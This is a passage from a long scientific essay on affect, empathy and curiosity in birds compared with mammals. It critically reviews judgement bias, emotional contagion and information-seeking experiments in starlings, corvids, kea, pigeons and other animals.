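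The claim about compassion and curiosity goes well beyond the cell counts, which show how varied the neurons are but not which motives they serve. The preprint has not been peer reviewed, and it proposes a division for vertebrates in general using data from mammals, mainly mice. Zaremba and colleagues' chicken atlas cannot test whether that division holds in birds, because they sampled the pallium but not the hypothalamus or brainstem. They did find that the adult hyperpallium and nidopallium contain several nearly identical cell types, which looks like the repetition the preprint would predict. A cell atlas of a whole crow brain would be a much better test.

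O'Connell and Hofmann's network also includes regions from both subsystems. Its hippocampus and striatum belong to the learning subsystem, while its hypothalamic regions, periaqueductal gray and ventral tegmental area belong to the steering subsystem. This probably makes sense, since an animal deciding whether to court or flee needs both its innate drives and what it remembers about the other animal.

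If the division is roughly right, evolution can make an animal much more intelligent without giving it new drives. The preprint notes that the cortex in the human lineage has doubled in size relative to the chimpanzee's in about six million years, mainly by adding copies of existing circuits. The enlarged nidopallium and mesopallium of corvids may be a similar case. This counts against the fixed-content reading, on which greater intelligence should bring new motives. It is compatible with functional dependence, because a learning subsystem without steering signals would have no way to determine which outcomes were good.

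### Two association areas, one source of dopamine

The connection from dopamine neurons to the striatum is old, and Medina and colleagues count it among the relatively well-conserved parts of the forebrain. The dopamine connection to the areas that birds and mammals use for their most demanding thinking has a different history. Mammals do much of this thinking with the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, and birds with the caudolateral nidopallium, at the back. Both areas combine information from several senses and connect with regions that control movement, and damage to either makes it harder for an animal to hold something in mind during a delay. But they grow from different parts of the embryonic pallium, and Medina and colleagues call their similarity a spectacular case of convergence.

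Both areas also receive unusually dense dopamine input. This similarity is slightly less surprising because researchers used dopamine to help identify the area in birds. Jesper Mogensen and Ivan Divac relied on its richness in dopamine, as well as on the effects of damage, when they proposed in the 1980s that pigeons had an equivalent of the prefrontal cortex. Dopamine fibres also reach the pallium in reptiles, so birds and mammals probably inherited a sparse dopamine supply and separately evolved denser input to association areas.

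Von Eugen, Tabrik, Güntürkün and colleagues (2020) mapped this dopamine input in pigeons, chickens, zebra finches and carrion crows. The layout in chickens closely resembled the one in pigeons. Crows and finches had a very different pattern, with four separate areas of dense input spread across the back of the forebrain. Chickens have the basic connection, so it cannot be what makes crows clever. The more elaborate layout may have more to do with being a songbird than with solving problems, since finches share it with crows.

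An association area that can represent many things needs a way to prioritize those that matter to the animal, and midbrain dopamine neurons already carried reward signals. In both birds and mammals, evolution connected this inherited reward system to association areas that the two groups had elaborated independently.

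## Evidence for affect in intelligent birds

A beak shows little expression, so researchers usually infer a bird's affect from its choices. They mainly use the judgement bias test, inferring an animal's mood from whether it treats an ambiguous signal as good or bad news. The idea comes from research showing that anxious people who hear "The doctor examined little Emily's growth" are more likely than others to think of a tumour rather than her height.

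### How the judgement bias test works

Harding, Paul and Mendl introduced the animal version in 2004. They trained rats to press a lever for food when they heard a tone of one pitch, and to leave the lever alone at another pitch to avoid a burst of unpleasant noise. Once the rats had learned this, the experimenters occasionally played tones in between. Rats from unpredictable housing pressed less often and more slowly at these tones than rats from stable housing. Researchers call such responses "pessimistic". Lagisz, Zidar and colleagues, in *Optimism, pessimism and judgement bias in animals*, use the word only as a label for the behaviour, without implying that a rat experiences pessimism as a person does.

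There is a good reason for mood to bias these responses. It could work as a Bayesian prior, an estimate of how likely good and bad outcomes are that the animal makes before it considers the signal itself. Suppose a starling has learned that white lids hide tasty worms and dark lids hide bitter ones, and now meets a pale grey lid. It should flip the lid if

p × V > (1 − p) × C

where p is its estimate of the chance that the worm is tasty, V is the value of a tasty worm and C is the cost of a bitter one. If V and C are both 1, flipping is worthwhile whenever p is above 0.5. Say the pale shade favours a tasty worm by 3 to 2. A bird that starts with even odds reaches p = 0.6 and flips. A bird whose life has recently gone badly might start with odds of 1 to 2, which brings the combined odds to 3 to 4, or p = 0.43, so it leaves the lid alone.

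But a bird that has only lost some of its appetite behaves in the same way. If p is still 0.6 but a tasty worm is now worth only 0.5, the bird won't flip the lid unless p is above 0.67. Checking that it still flips white lids can't distinguish the two explanations, because p is so high for a white lid that the bird would flip it even with a more pessimistic prior or a smaller appetite. A better test gives the animal a choice between two responses that both earn food, one a large amount and the other a small amount. A change in appetite then affects the value of both options and should not favour either much.

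### Starlings in bare and enriched cages

In *Performance on a categorisation task*, Bateson and Matheson (2007) trained six wild-caught starlings to flip cardboard lids off small dishes of mealworms. White lids covered mealworms injected with water, and dark grey lids covered mealworms injected with bitter quinine. Once the birds had learned which lids to flip, each spent a week in a bare cage and a week in a cage with natural branches, a water bath and a tray of bark to probe. In both cages, the experimenters sometimes offered lids of intermediate shades with no reward. The starlings flipped 94 per cent of the white lids in these trials and 11 per cent of the darkest. They were undecided only about the palest grey, which they flipped 46 per cent of the time.

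The starlings flipped fewer of these pale lids in the bare cages, but the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). The difference appeared only in the four birds that had the enriched cage first, and the effect of order was significant (p = 0.027). Bateson and Matheson had not predicted this. They concluded that losing enrichment makes starlings pessimistic, and noted that people also react more strongly to losses than to gains. That may be right, but only two birds experienced the cages in the opposite order.

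Matheson and two co-authors (2008) also found more optimistic responses in starlings kept in enriched cages, which were larger than the bare ones. They acknowledged that the birds in bare cages might have been less active or less hungry, rather than pessimistic. In *Stereotyping starlings are more 'pessimistic'* (Brilot, Asher and Bateson, 2010), eight starlings chose between two covered dishes. A dark background meant one dish held a large reward, and a light background meant the other held a small one. This design deals with the problem of appetite. Changing the cages had no effect on which dish the birds chose when the background was an intermediate shade.

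Brilot and colleagues suspected that their birds had quickly learned that ambiguous trials were never rewarded. If the starlings in the 2007 study learned this too, it could explain part of the odd result. Each starling saw the pale grey lid 36 times without a reward, so it had reason to flip it less often in the second week, whichever cage it was in. This learning would exaggerate any effect of the cage in the four birds that moved to bare cages and hide it in the other two.

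Brilot and colleagues found that birds that repeatedly somersaulted in their cages, a common sign of stress in captivity, chose the dish with the small reward more often when the shade was most ambiguous. Appetite doesn't explain this well, but the finding is a correlation in eight birds, and the somersaulting birds might differ from the others in many ways.

The wider evidence is also mixed. Lagisz and colleagues combined 459 effect sizes from 71 studies of 22 species, excluding drug experiments. Animals in better conditions responded more optimistically than animals in worse ones, but the overall effect was small. The effect was larger when they excluded responses to the trained signals, as expected if mood matters mainly when signals are ambiguous. It was also larger when they used only the signal at which the two groups differed most, but selecting the largest difference from each study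 exaggerates any real effect. Some individual studies found no effect or the opposite of the predicted one.

A more basic criticism is that apparent optimism may come from a shift in the animal's response curve. *Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (2023) tested bumblebees with colours on both sides of the rewarded one, whereas most studies test only colours between the rewarded one and the bad one. Animals trained on two signals often respond most strongly to something slightly beyond the rewarded signal, on the side away from the bad one. After a pleasant experience, the bees visited more of the ambiguous colours but fewer of the colours on the far side. Their whole response curve had moved, which a general expectation of good fortune would not produce. Bird studies could check for this by adding signals beyond the rewarded one, though not if the rewarded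 signal is already pure white.

### Crows after using tools

McCoy, Schiestl and colleagues (2019), in *New Caledonian Crows Behave Optimistically after Using Tools*, asked whether something an animal does can improve its mood, whereas most of these experiments test the effect of something that happens to the animal. They caught 15 wild crows and taught them that a box on one side of a table held three cubes of meat, while the same box on the other side held a quarter of a cube. The crows took 3.8 seconds on average to reach the box on the side with more meat and 25 seconds on the other side, out of a maximum of 30. The researchers then measured how fast the crows approached the box when it stood in the middle.

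Before each test, the crow got the same amount of meat in one of four ways. It extracted the meat from an apparatus with a stick, took it from the same apparatus with its beak, collected four small pieces from one spot on the table, or flew to four places in the aviary to collect them. Crows approached the middle box faster after using the stick than after using the beak (Bayes factor 28.7, meaning that the data were about 29 times as probable if the two conditions differed as if they did not). They were also faster after collecting the pieces from the table than after flying to get them (Bayes factor 7.6). Since using the stick took more effort than using the beak, and effort seemed to slow the crows down in the other comparison, McCoy and colleagues concluded that the crows enjoy using tools.

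The comparison between easy and scattered meals has two confounds. In the easy condition the crow had just found food on the table where the test box stood, so it may have expected more food there, and it had also done less flying. The tool result avoids these problems, but approach speed was the only measure, and tool use might have left the crows more aroused and therefore quicker at everything. An aroused crow would also hurry to the box on the poor side, but the crows had practice trials with the rich and poor boxes only before each experience, not after it, so the experiment cannot separate optimism from a general increase in speed. McCoy and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with more than one ambiguous position.

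They also grant that approach speed measures wanting, and that they infer liking from it. That inference would have failed for Berridge's high-dopamine mice. The experiment is good evidence that using a tool leaves a crow in a different state from using its beak, and that this state affects its next decision. Enjoyment is a plausible interpretation of that state, but the evidence for it is weaker.

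### Moods that spread

Affect has a social function too if one animal's state can change another's. In *Negative emotional contagion and cognitive bias in common ravens*, Adriaense, Martin and colleagues (2019) tested ravens in pairs. Both birds first took a judgement bias test. The experimenters then showed one raven a food it liked and one it disliked, and removed one of them. The other raven could see its companion but not the food. Each bird took part four times, twice with the treat and twice with the undesired food, according to Science News' *Bad moods could be contagious among ravens* (2019). When retested, observers took much longer to investigate the ambiguous box if they had watched a companion left with the undesired food. They showed no corresponding optimism after watching a companion left with the treat.

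Observers showed few outward signs of distress, so they were probably not just copying their companion's movements. *Emotions spread like contagious diseases*, a 2025 review, takes this as evidence against the common view that emotional contagion begins with mimicry. Ravens may also lack contagious yawning, the standard example of contagious behaviour. *No Evidence for Contagious Yawning in Juvenile Ravens* (2022) reported that young ravens do not catch yawns from one another.

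But the observers might have learned something about the food rather than taken on their companion's mood. A raven that sees its companion react badly to a meal has reason to expect poor food that day, so it should be slower to approach an ambiguous box whether or not it feels anything. The experimenters could test this with an ambiguous signal unrelated to food, because a low mood should still affect the ravens' response, while an expectation of poor food should not. The ravens also kept responding to the signal that meant no reward, which suggests that some of them had not fully learned the task. The result should be replicated in a larger study before anyone relies on it heavily.

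The lack of positive contagion in ravens may mean that bad moods are easier to provoke or notice than good ones. *Watching others in a positive state does not induce optimism bias* (2021) also reports no positive contagion in marmosets, which behaved more as if they were competing with the animal they watched.

Better evidence that good moods spread comes from play. The kea, a large parrot from the mountains of New Zealand, gives a distinct call when playing. Schwing and colleagues (2017), in *Positive emotional contagion in a New Zealand parrot*, played recordings of this call to wild kea. Masterson, in *New Zealand parrots enjoy a good laugh*, reports that each playback lasted five minutes and that the control sounds included other kea calls and the song of a robin. Kea played much more during the play call than before it, after it or during any of the controls.

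In TheScienceBreaker's *'Laughing' together*, two members of the team explain why they do not think the call is an invitation. Many birds that heard it started new games with other idle birds, or played alone with objects or in the air, instead of joining a game already in progress. They also looked for the source of the call no more than they did for a plain tone. General arousal is an unlikely explanation too, because other kea calls did not have the same effect. The birds might have learned to associate the sound with play, so that hearing it puts them in the mood to play, much as the smell of cooking makes people hungry. That would still be a change in motivation, but it would depend on learning.

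Osvath and Sima (2014) found that subadult ravens in a group tend to play at the same time, and suggested emotional contagion as the cause. The birds could also play at the same time because they are all well fed and safe at that moment. *Early evidence for emotional play contagion in juvenile ravens* (Wenig, Boucherie and Bugnyar, 2021) added support from younger birds. *Testing the contagious nature of allopreening* (2022) found that ravens that had watched others preen each other were more likely to preen a companion themselves than at comparable times when they had not. They also sat closer together and were friendlier in other ways, which suggests a change of mood, but the paper notes that these friendly acts could have been unfinished attempts at preening.

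In *Do Ravens Show Consolation?*, Fraser and Bugnyar (2010) found that after fights between captive ravens, some bystanders made friendly contact with the victim. They did so especially after intense fights, and usually had a valuable relationship with the victim, as one would expect if they were responding to a partner's distress. Victims also sought out bystanders and were less likely to be attacked again when they did, so part of the behaviour may be about protection. Fraser and Bugnyar did not establish what the bystanders felt or wanted. Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) point out in *Animal empathy reconsidered* that comforting contact can also calm the comforter, so a raven might approach a distressed partner mainly to relieve its own distress, though it would still be responding to the partner's state.

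### From biased choices to felt emotion

Bateson and Matheson thought that we might eventually learn about animals' feelings from judgement bias. They argued that the bias may arise in people because conscious feelings enter directly into judgement, so a similar bias in an animal may indicate conscious emotion. Lagisz and colleagues are more cautious and hold that the subjective part of an animal's affect cannot currently be measured directly.

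The cautious view is better supported. The starling calculation works if a number falls after bad experiences and feeds into the bird's next decision, whether or not the bird feels anything. LeDoux's distinction between defensive reactions and felt fear applies here too. Honeybees and fruit flies also become pessimistic after experimenters shake them, so anyone who treats this bias as proof of feeling has to accept that bees and flies have feelings too. Some people accept this, but they need a further argument.

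The bias is still some evidence of feeling, because feelings produce it in people. How strong this evidence is depends on one's theory of consciousness, which the experiments do not test. The evidence that birds have affect, whether or not they feel it, is reasonably good, although several of the studies are weak.

### Canids, corvids and convergence

In a recent comparison of social affect in birds and mammals, Newen and colleagues count a response as a candidate for empathy if one animal registers another's affective state and this directly shapes its own behaviour. They score each species on five dimensions, each made up of four or five abilities. An ability gets 0 if absent, 2 if weakly present and 4 if strongly present, and the score for a dimension is the average. Humans get 4 throughout. Averaging their published scores for the other groups gives the following profiles.

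| Dimension | Rats and mice | Great apes | Dogs and wolves | Corvids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registering another's affective state | 2.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Registering another's situation | 1.2 | 4.0 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
| Taking another's perspective | 0.4 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Behavioural flexibility | 3.2 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Social coordination | 2.4 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

Newen and colleagues emphasise that corvids resemble dogs and wolves despite being distantly related, and attribute this to convergent evolution, especially since both families include social species. By their scores, corvids are even closer to apes. The differences across the five dimensions add up to 2.5 points between corvids and canids and 1.3 between corvids and apes.

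Most of the abilities behind these scores, however, are cognitive, such as tool use, reversal learning, gaze following and remembering individuals. Corvids and apes would score alike on these even if they had nothing in common emotionally. The scores are also coarse, and each group gets credit for the best evidence from any of its species, so a difference of a fraction of a point means little.

The ability closest to affect is sensitivity to whether another animal's state is good or bad, which researchers usually test through emotional contagion. Rodents (rats and mice), apes, corvids and canids all get the top score for it. Consolation scores do not follow intelligence either, since rodents, apes and corvids get 4 and canids get 2. Rodents score far lower than the other groups on perspective-taking and on understanding another's situation. In these profiles, then, rats and ravens differ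 mostly in what they can work out about a companion, and much less in whether the companion's state affects them.

This is roughly what one would expect if birds and mammals inherited the affective part and evolved the cognitive part separately. Newen and colleagues do not test that alternative. They decline to start from brain comparisons, arguing that nobody has found a single neural basis for empathy even in humans and that bird brains are organised very differently. That is sensible for describing behaviour, but a comparison of four groups of living animals, three of them mammals, cannot establish that the common ancestor lacked these responses. Sociality in both families cannot establish it either, because social life could just as well have preserved or strengthened an inherited response as produced a new one.

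Chickens are a better guide to which responses evolved early in birds. In *Avian Maternal Response to Chick Distress* (Edgar et al., 2011), hens watched puffs of air being blown at their chicks. The hens' heart rates rose, and they became more alert, preened less and called to the chicks more. *No Evidence for Emotional Empathy in Chickens Observing Familiar Adult Conspecifics* (Edgar et al., 2012) reports no comparable reaction when hens watched the same thing done to adult hens they knew. A response to the distress of one's own young may therefore be widespread among birds, and perhaps much older than birds if the common ancestor of birds and mammals cared for its young. The response may have extended to adult companions later, in lineages where lasting partnerships matter.

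Evidence from voles suggests that this extension has more to do with social life than with intelligence. Burkett and colleagues (2016) found that prairie voles, which form lasting pairs, groom a stressed companion more than usual, while the closely related meadow voles, which do not form such pairs, show no such response. If ravens console their partners for a similar reason, then consolation is partly convergent, and joint selection explains it better than any direct effect of intelligence.

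### Do cleverer birds show more affect?

If intelligence brought affect with it, ravens and crows should show more affect than chickens and quail. The evidence is thin, but so far it gives no sign of that, and a bird evidently does not need a crow's abilities to show an optimistic or pessimistic bias when tested. Salmeto and colleagues (2011) found pessimistic responses in chicks isolated from their companions. Zidar and colleagues (2018) found that stress made female chickens more pessimistic, and that living in a more complex environment protected them. *Toutouwai display positive judgement bias when tested in the wild* (Shaw and Løvlie, 2025) reports an optimistic bias in a small New Zealand songbird.

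It is harder to say whether the bias is stronger in clever birds. The size of the effect depends on how unpleasant the treatment was, how valuable the food was and how easily the species can tell the signals apart, so a larger effect in crows than in hens might have nothing to do with intelligence. Lagisz and colleagues set out to examine species among other factors, but the possible influences they found were the type of task, the way the experimenters rewarded or punished responses, and the animals' sex. Their analysis had only about three studies per species on average, so it would probably have missed a modest trend with intelligence.

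A fair comparison would train crows, hens and quail on the same active-choice task until they performed equally well, then make a change that matters to all of them, such as separating them from a companion. If affect comes from shared inheritance, the resulting biases should be similar in size across the species, but if it is linked to intelligence, they should be largest in crows. A difference between crows and hens alone would not be enough to show a link with intelligence, because the two also differ in diet, domestication and social life. Finding larger biases in the more intelligent species within several bird families would be more convincing.

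Intelligent birds may still differ from other birds in what can change their affective state. A New Caledonian crow's state changes with how it obtained its meat, and a raven's changes with how a companion reacts to food that the raven cannot see. An animal that understands more of what is happening around it has more to be pleased or upset about, even if its affective system is no stronger than a hen's.

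## Curiosity and play in birds and mammals

Clever birds and mammals seem to share some motives, and curiosity is the one most obviously connected with intelligence, because an animal that investigates more has more to learn from. But people use the word for several kinds of behaviour, which may have different causes and evolutionary histories.

### Kinds of curiosity

The simplest form of curiosity is attraction to novelty, which the psychologist Daniel Berlyne called perceptual curiosity. An animal approaches or stares at something unfamiliar, then loses interest as it becomes familiar. This doesn't take much intelligence. *To know or not to know?* (Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues, 2024) describes classic experiments in which rats spent more time in unfamiliar parts of a maze and learned its layout without any reward.

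Play can continue long after an object stops being new. In *The Genesis of Animal Play* (2005), Gordon Burghardt counts behaviour as play if it isn't fully functional at the time, seems voluntary or rewarding in itself, and differs from the serious version in form or timing. The animal must also repeat the behaviour, but not in a fixed form, and begin it while relaxed. These last conditions exclude the repetitive somersaults of stressed starlings. Corinne Hutt, who watched young children with a new toy in the 1960s, thought that children explore a toy to find out what it does and play with it to find out what they can do with it.

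Rhesus monkeys will work at mechanical puzzles for no reward. According to *The Emerging Neuroscience of Intrinsic Motivation* (Di Domenico and Ryan, 2017), Harry Harlow coined the term "intrinsic motivation" to describe this, and found that the monkeys spontaneously handled the puzzles less once he introduced rewards. If they had been working in the hope of food, rewards should have made them more eager.

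Animals do much of their information-seeking to get something else they want. A crow that looks into a tube before choosing it gets more food than one that guesses, so hunger is enough to explain why it looks. Epistemic curiosity means seeking information for its own sake. This describes the animal's motive, and the behavior can still have an evolutionary benefit, since an animal that explores with no other goal may well use what it learns later. To test for epistemic curiosity, experimenters have to make sure that the information cannot change what the animal gets.

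### Kea, children and a box that stops working

Smith, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Curiosity in Kea Parrots and Human Children*, tried to do this with 17 adult kea in Austria and a group of three-year-olds in California. They preregistered a hypothesis and main analyses for both experiments.

The apparatus was a transparent box with a wooden arm running through it and a peanut on a tray balanced on the far end of the arm. When a kea pushed a stick into the box, the arm slid out from under the tray, which dropped and released the peanut. Once the birds had learned this, the experimenter could secretly disable the box by removing a small block from a hinge in the arm, so that the tray stayed up when the bird pushed the stick in. The experimenter then walked over, opened the lid and put the peanut where it would normally have landed. On trials when the box worked, the experimenter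 went through the same movements without a peanut. The kea got its food either way, so it didn't need to investigate the failure to get fed.

The bird then had thirty seconds with the box. A sheet of cardboard hid the mechanism from the front, but the side was clear, and Smith and colleagues recorded whether the bird peeked in. If kea want to know why something has stopped working, they should peek more after a failure. Fifteen of the 17 kea peeked at least once over eight working and eight failing trials, but they were no more likely to peek after failures than after successes (p = 0.94), nor did they peek sooner or for longer.

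The children used a similar box that released a sticker. Each had four working trials followed by four failing ones, and the experimenter went away for most of the thirty seconds, leaving a parent or teacher nearby. Only 15 of the 31 children who completed the experiment peeked. They tended to peek more after failures, but in the preregistered analysis the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.084). In exploratory analyses, Smith and colleagues found a significant difference when they compared the number of peeks (p = 0.036) and when they considered only the time when the experimenter was away (p = 0.035). Nine children also tried to communicate with the experimenter, and all nine first did so on a failing trial. But the failing trials always came last, so the children may just have become more confident by then.

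Smith and colleagues conclude that the children showed epistemic curiosity in this situation and the kea did not. That reading is reasonable, but two features of the study weaken the evidence for it. They analysed the two species separately, and a significant result in one but not the other does not establish that the species differ. The children also received spoken instructions, which could not be given to the kea.

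The kea experiment also had modest statistical power. Smith and colleagues estimated in advance that it had a 66 to 74 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. It would therefore miss such an effect about three times in ten, whereas if kea did not respond to the surprise at all, it would give a non-significant result 95 per cent of the time. A non-significant result is therefore only about three times as probable if there is no effect, which would move an undecided person from 50 per cent to about 76 per cent confidence that there is none. The kea behaved almost identically in the two conditions, which is stronger evidence against a large effect than a result just short of significance would be, but they could still have responded slightly.

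More kea than children peeked (88 per cent against 48 per cent), but this may partly be because each kea had 16 test trials and each child had eight. If every child had the same independent chance of peeking on every trial, about 73 per cent of them would have peeked at least once in 16 trials.

Kea and children are therefore both curious in the sense of being inclined to explore, but only the children showed some sign of wanting an explanation when something unexpected happened. Kea may simply like peeking. In an earlier experiment mentioned by Smith and colleagues, kea had to look into two tubes to find food, and they kept looking into both tubes, from both ends, after they had seen where the food was. A bird that peeks so readily might not peek more often when surprised. The kea may also not have found the failure surprising, since the peanut arrived anyway. Smith and colleagues suggest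 making peeking more effortful, so that birds do it only when they want the information, and measuring separately whether they notice that the box has failed.

Experiments on other animals have not clearly separated curiosity from practical interest. Povinelli and Dunphy-Lelii trained chimpanzees and five-year-old children to stand a block upright for a reward, then gave them identical-looking blocks with a shifted centre of gravity that would not stand. Only the children inspected these blocks more. But a chimpanzee whose block fell got no food, so the experiment did not separate curiosity from a reaction to losing the reward, as Smith and colleagues point out. Ajuwon and colleagues report in their review that Eurasian jays inspect cups for longer after an experimenter has secretly swapped the food inside. But a jay has a practical interest in where its food went.

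### Wanting to know what is coming

Researchers can also test for epistemic curiosity by offering animals information about a reward they can't influence. Bromberg-Martin and Hikosaka (2009), in *Midbrain dopamine neurons signal preference for advance information about upcoming rewards*, gave macaque monkeys a water reward that varied in size. The monkeys could choose to see a symbol that revealed the size a few seconds early or one that revealed nothing. They got the same amount of water on average either way, but came to choose the informative symbol almost every time. The dopamine neurons that signal how much water a monkey can expect also responded to the prospect of information.

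These monkeys may have wanted to end their uncertainty, or they may just have liked seeing a symbol they associated with a large drink. Daddaoua, Lopes and Gottlieb (2016), in *Intrinsically motivated oculomotor exploration guided by uncertainty reduction and conditioned reinforcement*, designed a task to separate these motives. A cue first told the monkey that its chance of a reward was 0, 50 or 100 per cent. Three white patches then appeared, one of which hid a second cue that showed whether the reward would come. The monkey could uncover a patch by looking at it for 0.3 seconds, but this did not affect whether or when the reward came.

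A monkey that cares only about uncertainty should search only after the 50 per cent cue, while one that only wants good news should search most after the 100 per cent cue. Both monkeys searched most after the 50 per cent cue, but they also searched a lot after the 100 per cent cue, when they had nothing left to learn, and far less after the 0 per cent cue. Both motives therefore seem to have influenced their searching. The monkeys also differed in how much they searched, with one uncovering nothing on 9 per cent of trials after the 50 per cent cue and the other on 57 per cent.

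Pigeons will give up food for advance information. In *Suboptimal choice behavior by pigeons* (2010), Stagner and Zentall found that hungry pigeons preferred an informative option that led to food 20 per cent of the time to an uninformative one that led to food 50 per cent of the time. *Suboptimal Choice in Pigeons* describes a typical version. Choosing the informative option turns on a red light on 20 per cent of trials, and food always follows ten seconds later. On the other 80 per cent it turns on a blue light, and no food comes. Choosing the other option turns on a green or yellow light, and food follows half the time whichever colour appears. Over 100 choices, a pigeon that always picks the informative option gets 20 meals instead of 50.

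Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found the same thing in starlings. With the same odds, six birds came to choose the informative option 99.9 per cent of the time. They kept choosing it when it paid only 10 per cent of the time, and so missed out on 80 per cent of the food they could have had. When it paid 5 per cent of the time, they chose it about 75 per cent of the time on average, but the birds varied so much that this was not significantly different from chance. When it never paid, they switched to the other option. When they could choose directly between the coloured lights, they preferred certain food to a 50 per cent chance, and a 50 per cent chance to none, so they had not misunderstood the signals.

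Vasconcelos and colleagues offer an explanation of the starlings' choices that doesn't require them to be curious or to value knowledge more than food. A wild predator that sees its prey escape gives up the chase and looks for something else, so it rarely spends time waiting for a meal it knows will not come. Natural selection would therefore have done little to make predators take such waiting time into account. In the laboratory, however, the bird has to wait the full ten seconds after the bad-news light.

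Suppose the bird leaves this time out when it judges how quickly each option yields food. Over 100 choices, the informative option yields 20 meals, and the bird counts only the 20 × 10 = 200 seconds of waiting that ended in food, which makes one meal every 10 seconds. The uninformative option yields 50 meals, but the bird is uncertain every time and counts all 1,000 seconds, which makes one meal every 20 seconds. The informative option therefore looks twice as good, even though it yields less food. Lowering its chance of food to 10 per cent doesn't change the rate the bird calculates, because 10 meals in 100 seconds is still one every 10 seconds.

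The explanation works only if the birds also ignore the time between trials, which was 25 seconds in the main starling experiment. If they counted it, the informative option would bring 20 meals in 2,700 seconds and the other would bring 50 in 3,500, so they should choose the option with 50 meals. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that animals do ignore this time, because both options share it and it cancels out when the animal compares them.

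They tested the idea by delaying the informative signal until the ten seconds were over. The starlings then never had to wait knowing that no food would come, and they almost always chose the option with more food. The foraging explanation predicts this result, but so does the curiosity explanation, because a signal that arrives with the outcome gives no advance information.

Many researchers prefer a third explanation, in which the animal is attracted to the light that means food and largely ignores the light that means none. This would help explain why pigeons choose a gamble that gives them less food. *Macphail (1987) Revisited* reports that Zentall and Stagner found pigeons preferred a 20 per cent chance of ten pellets, with a light to signal a win, to a certain three, although the gamble yields only two pellets on average. The review by Ajuwon and colleagues reports that pigeons also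 show little interest in signals that can only bring bad news, which an animal that wanted to reduce its uncertainty should value too. But when Vasconcelos and colleagues removed the light that meant food and kept the one that meant none, starlings at first avoided the informative option and then came to prefer it as strongly as before. The starlings may have taken the absence of the no-food light as a sign of food, but in that case the attraction does not depend on a particular light.

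If ordinary conditioning were enough to produce a preference for information, any animal that learns by conditioning should have it. In *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2025) gave eight goldfish more than 500 choices each between an informative and an uninformative option that were equally rewarding. The fish learned the signals, swimming away from the feeder when the signal meant no food and staying near it when food was possible, but they developed no preference for the informative option. Ajuwon and colleagues suggest that birds and mammals may have evolved a sensitivity to uncertainty that goldfish lack. However, the goldfish also did not prefer the signal for certain food to a signal for a 50 per cent chance. If the signal for certain food did not especially attract them, the conditioning explanation would not predict a preference for the informative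 option, so the result is weaker evidence against that explanation than it first seems.

Macaques currently provide the best evidence that a nonhuman animal wants information for its own sake. Rats, mice, pigeons and starlings also choose advance information, though none of them solve problems as well as apes or crows. Pigeons keep choosing it even when they have to give up more for it than rats will. By this measure pigeons would be more curious than rats, which is a good reason not to use it to compare curiosity across species.

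Because the preference appears in ordinary birds and mammals, both groups could plausibly have inherited it from a common ancestor, though they could also have evolved it separately. Tests on lizards and turtles would help distinguish between these explanations.

### Finches that sing to nobody

Male zebra finches sing hundreds of songs a day even when they are alone. This singing seems to be partly practice, so it resembles play more than a search for information. Because no food or mate rewards it, researchers can use it to study intrinsic motivation in a bird's brain.

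Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2021), in *Intrinsic motivation for singing in songbirds is enhanced by temporary singing suppression*, stopped young adult male songbirds from singing by turning off the lights for half an hour or five hours. After five hours of darkness, the birds started singing sooner, and for a while they sang at almost twice their usual rate. Darkness was not the cause, because stopping birds from singing in full light, with a small weight that kept them from taking up the singing posture, had a similar effect.

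They then tested which chemical signals this motivation depends on by measuring the delay before a bird's first song. A bird that has not yet sung has had no pleasure from singing, so the delay should reflect wanting rather than liking. A high dose of haloperidol, which blocks one type of dopamine receptor, made the delay much longer, and three of the nine birds did not sing in the next seven hours. The drug had no significant effect on how much they hopped and flew, so it had not just made them sluggish. Naloxone, which blocks opioid receptors, had no significant effect on the delay, but the birds tended to start later, and an experiment on nine birds could easily miss a moderate effect.

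Kim and colleagues injected the drugs into the body, so the experiment does not show where in the brain dopamine acts. It probably does not act through the dopamine neurons that signal errors to the song region of the striatum. Damaging that pathway does not stop finches from singing alone, and stimulating it does not change how often they sing. Dopamine may therefore both motivate the bird to practice and, separately, signal how well it sang.

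Di Domenico and Ryan trace human curiosity to old mammalian systems for exploration and play, especially Panksepp's SEEKING system, which relies on dopamine. Evidence from zebra finches suggests that birds use dopamine in a similar way when they practise for no external reward. Since zebra finches are not known for problem-solving, shared inheritance explains this use of dopamine better than intelligence does.

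The motivation also changed with age. Older finches sang less, and five hours of silence did not make them start sooner. Kim and colleagues suggest that a bird needs less practice once its song is stable. If so, the urge to sing declines when there is less to gain from practice, though the bird can still sing well.

### Equally able, unequally curious

In *Neophilia and Exploration in Juvenile Common Ravens* (1995), Bernd Heinrich found that hand-raised young ravens were strongly attracted to almost any unfamiliar object. As they learned which things were edible, they lost interest in the rest. Adult ravens tend to be very wary of new objects and may avoid food that has something strange next to it. Young ravens have to discover what they can eat. Adults already know, and they have more to lose from approaching a trap or a sleeping predator, so their curiosity declines without any loss of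 intelligence.

Adult kea, by contrast, are famous for approaching unfamiliar things and taking them apart. Parrots and corvids perform similarly on many tests of problem-solving, so this looks like a difference in motivation. *Flexibility in Problem Solving and Tool Use of Kea and New Caledonian Crows* (Auersperg et al., 2011) compared kea with New Caledonian crows, which are also wary of novelty. The birds could get food from a box in four ways, and the experimenters blocked each solution once a bird had mastered it. The kea handled the box more, found several solutions sooner and switched faster when one stopped working. But one of the six kea and one of the five crows eventually mastered all four. This is too few birds to establish that the species are equally able, but it illustrates how an early score can partly measure willingness to touch the box.

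Wariness may also delay exploration without reducing it. In *The temporal dependence of exploration on neotic style in birds*, O'Hara and colleagues (2017) trained four corvid and five parrot species on a touchscreen and occasionally showed them unfamiliar pictures. Birds that were slow to approach new things explored the pictures about as much as bolder birds, but later in training. Juveniles seemed to explore more than adults, and individuals within a species differed considerably. A short test with a strange object could therefore make a cautious species look incurious when it is only slow to start.

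Differences within the crow family suggest that a species' way of life affects how it responds to new objects. Miller and colleagues (2022), in *Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids*, compared ten species and found that fear of new objects varied with urban habitat use and flock size, among other factors. Joint selection predicts this pattern. It can also explain why kea are so bold, since they evolved with few ground predators in mountains where food is scarce and varied.

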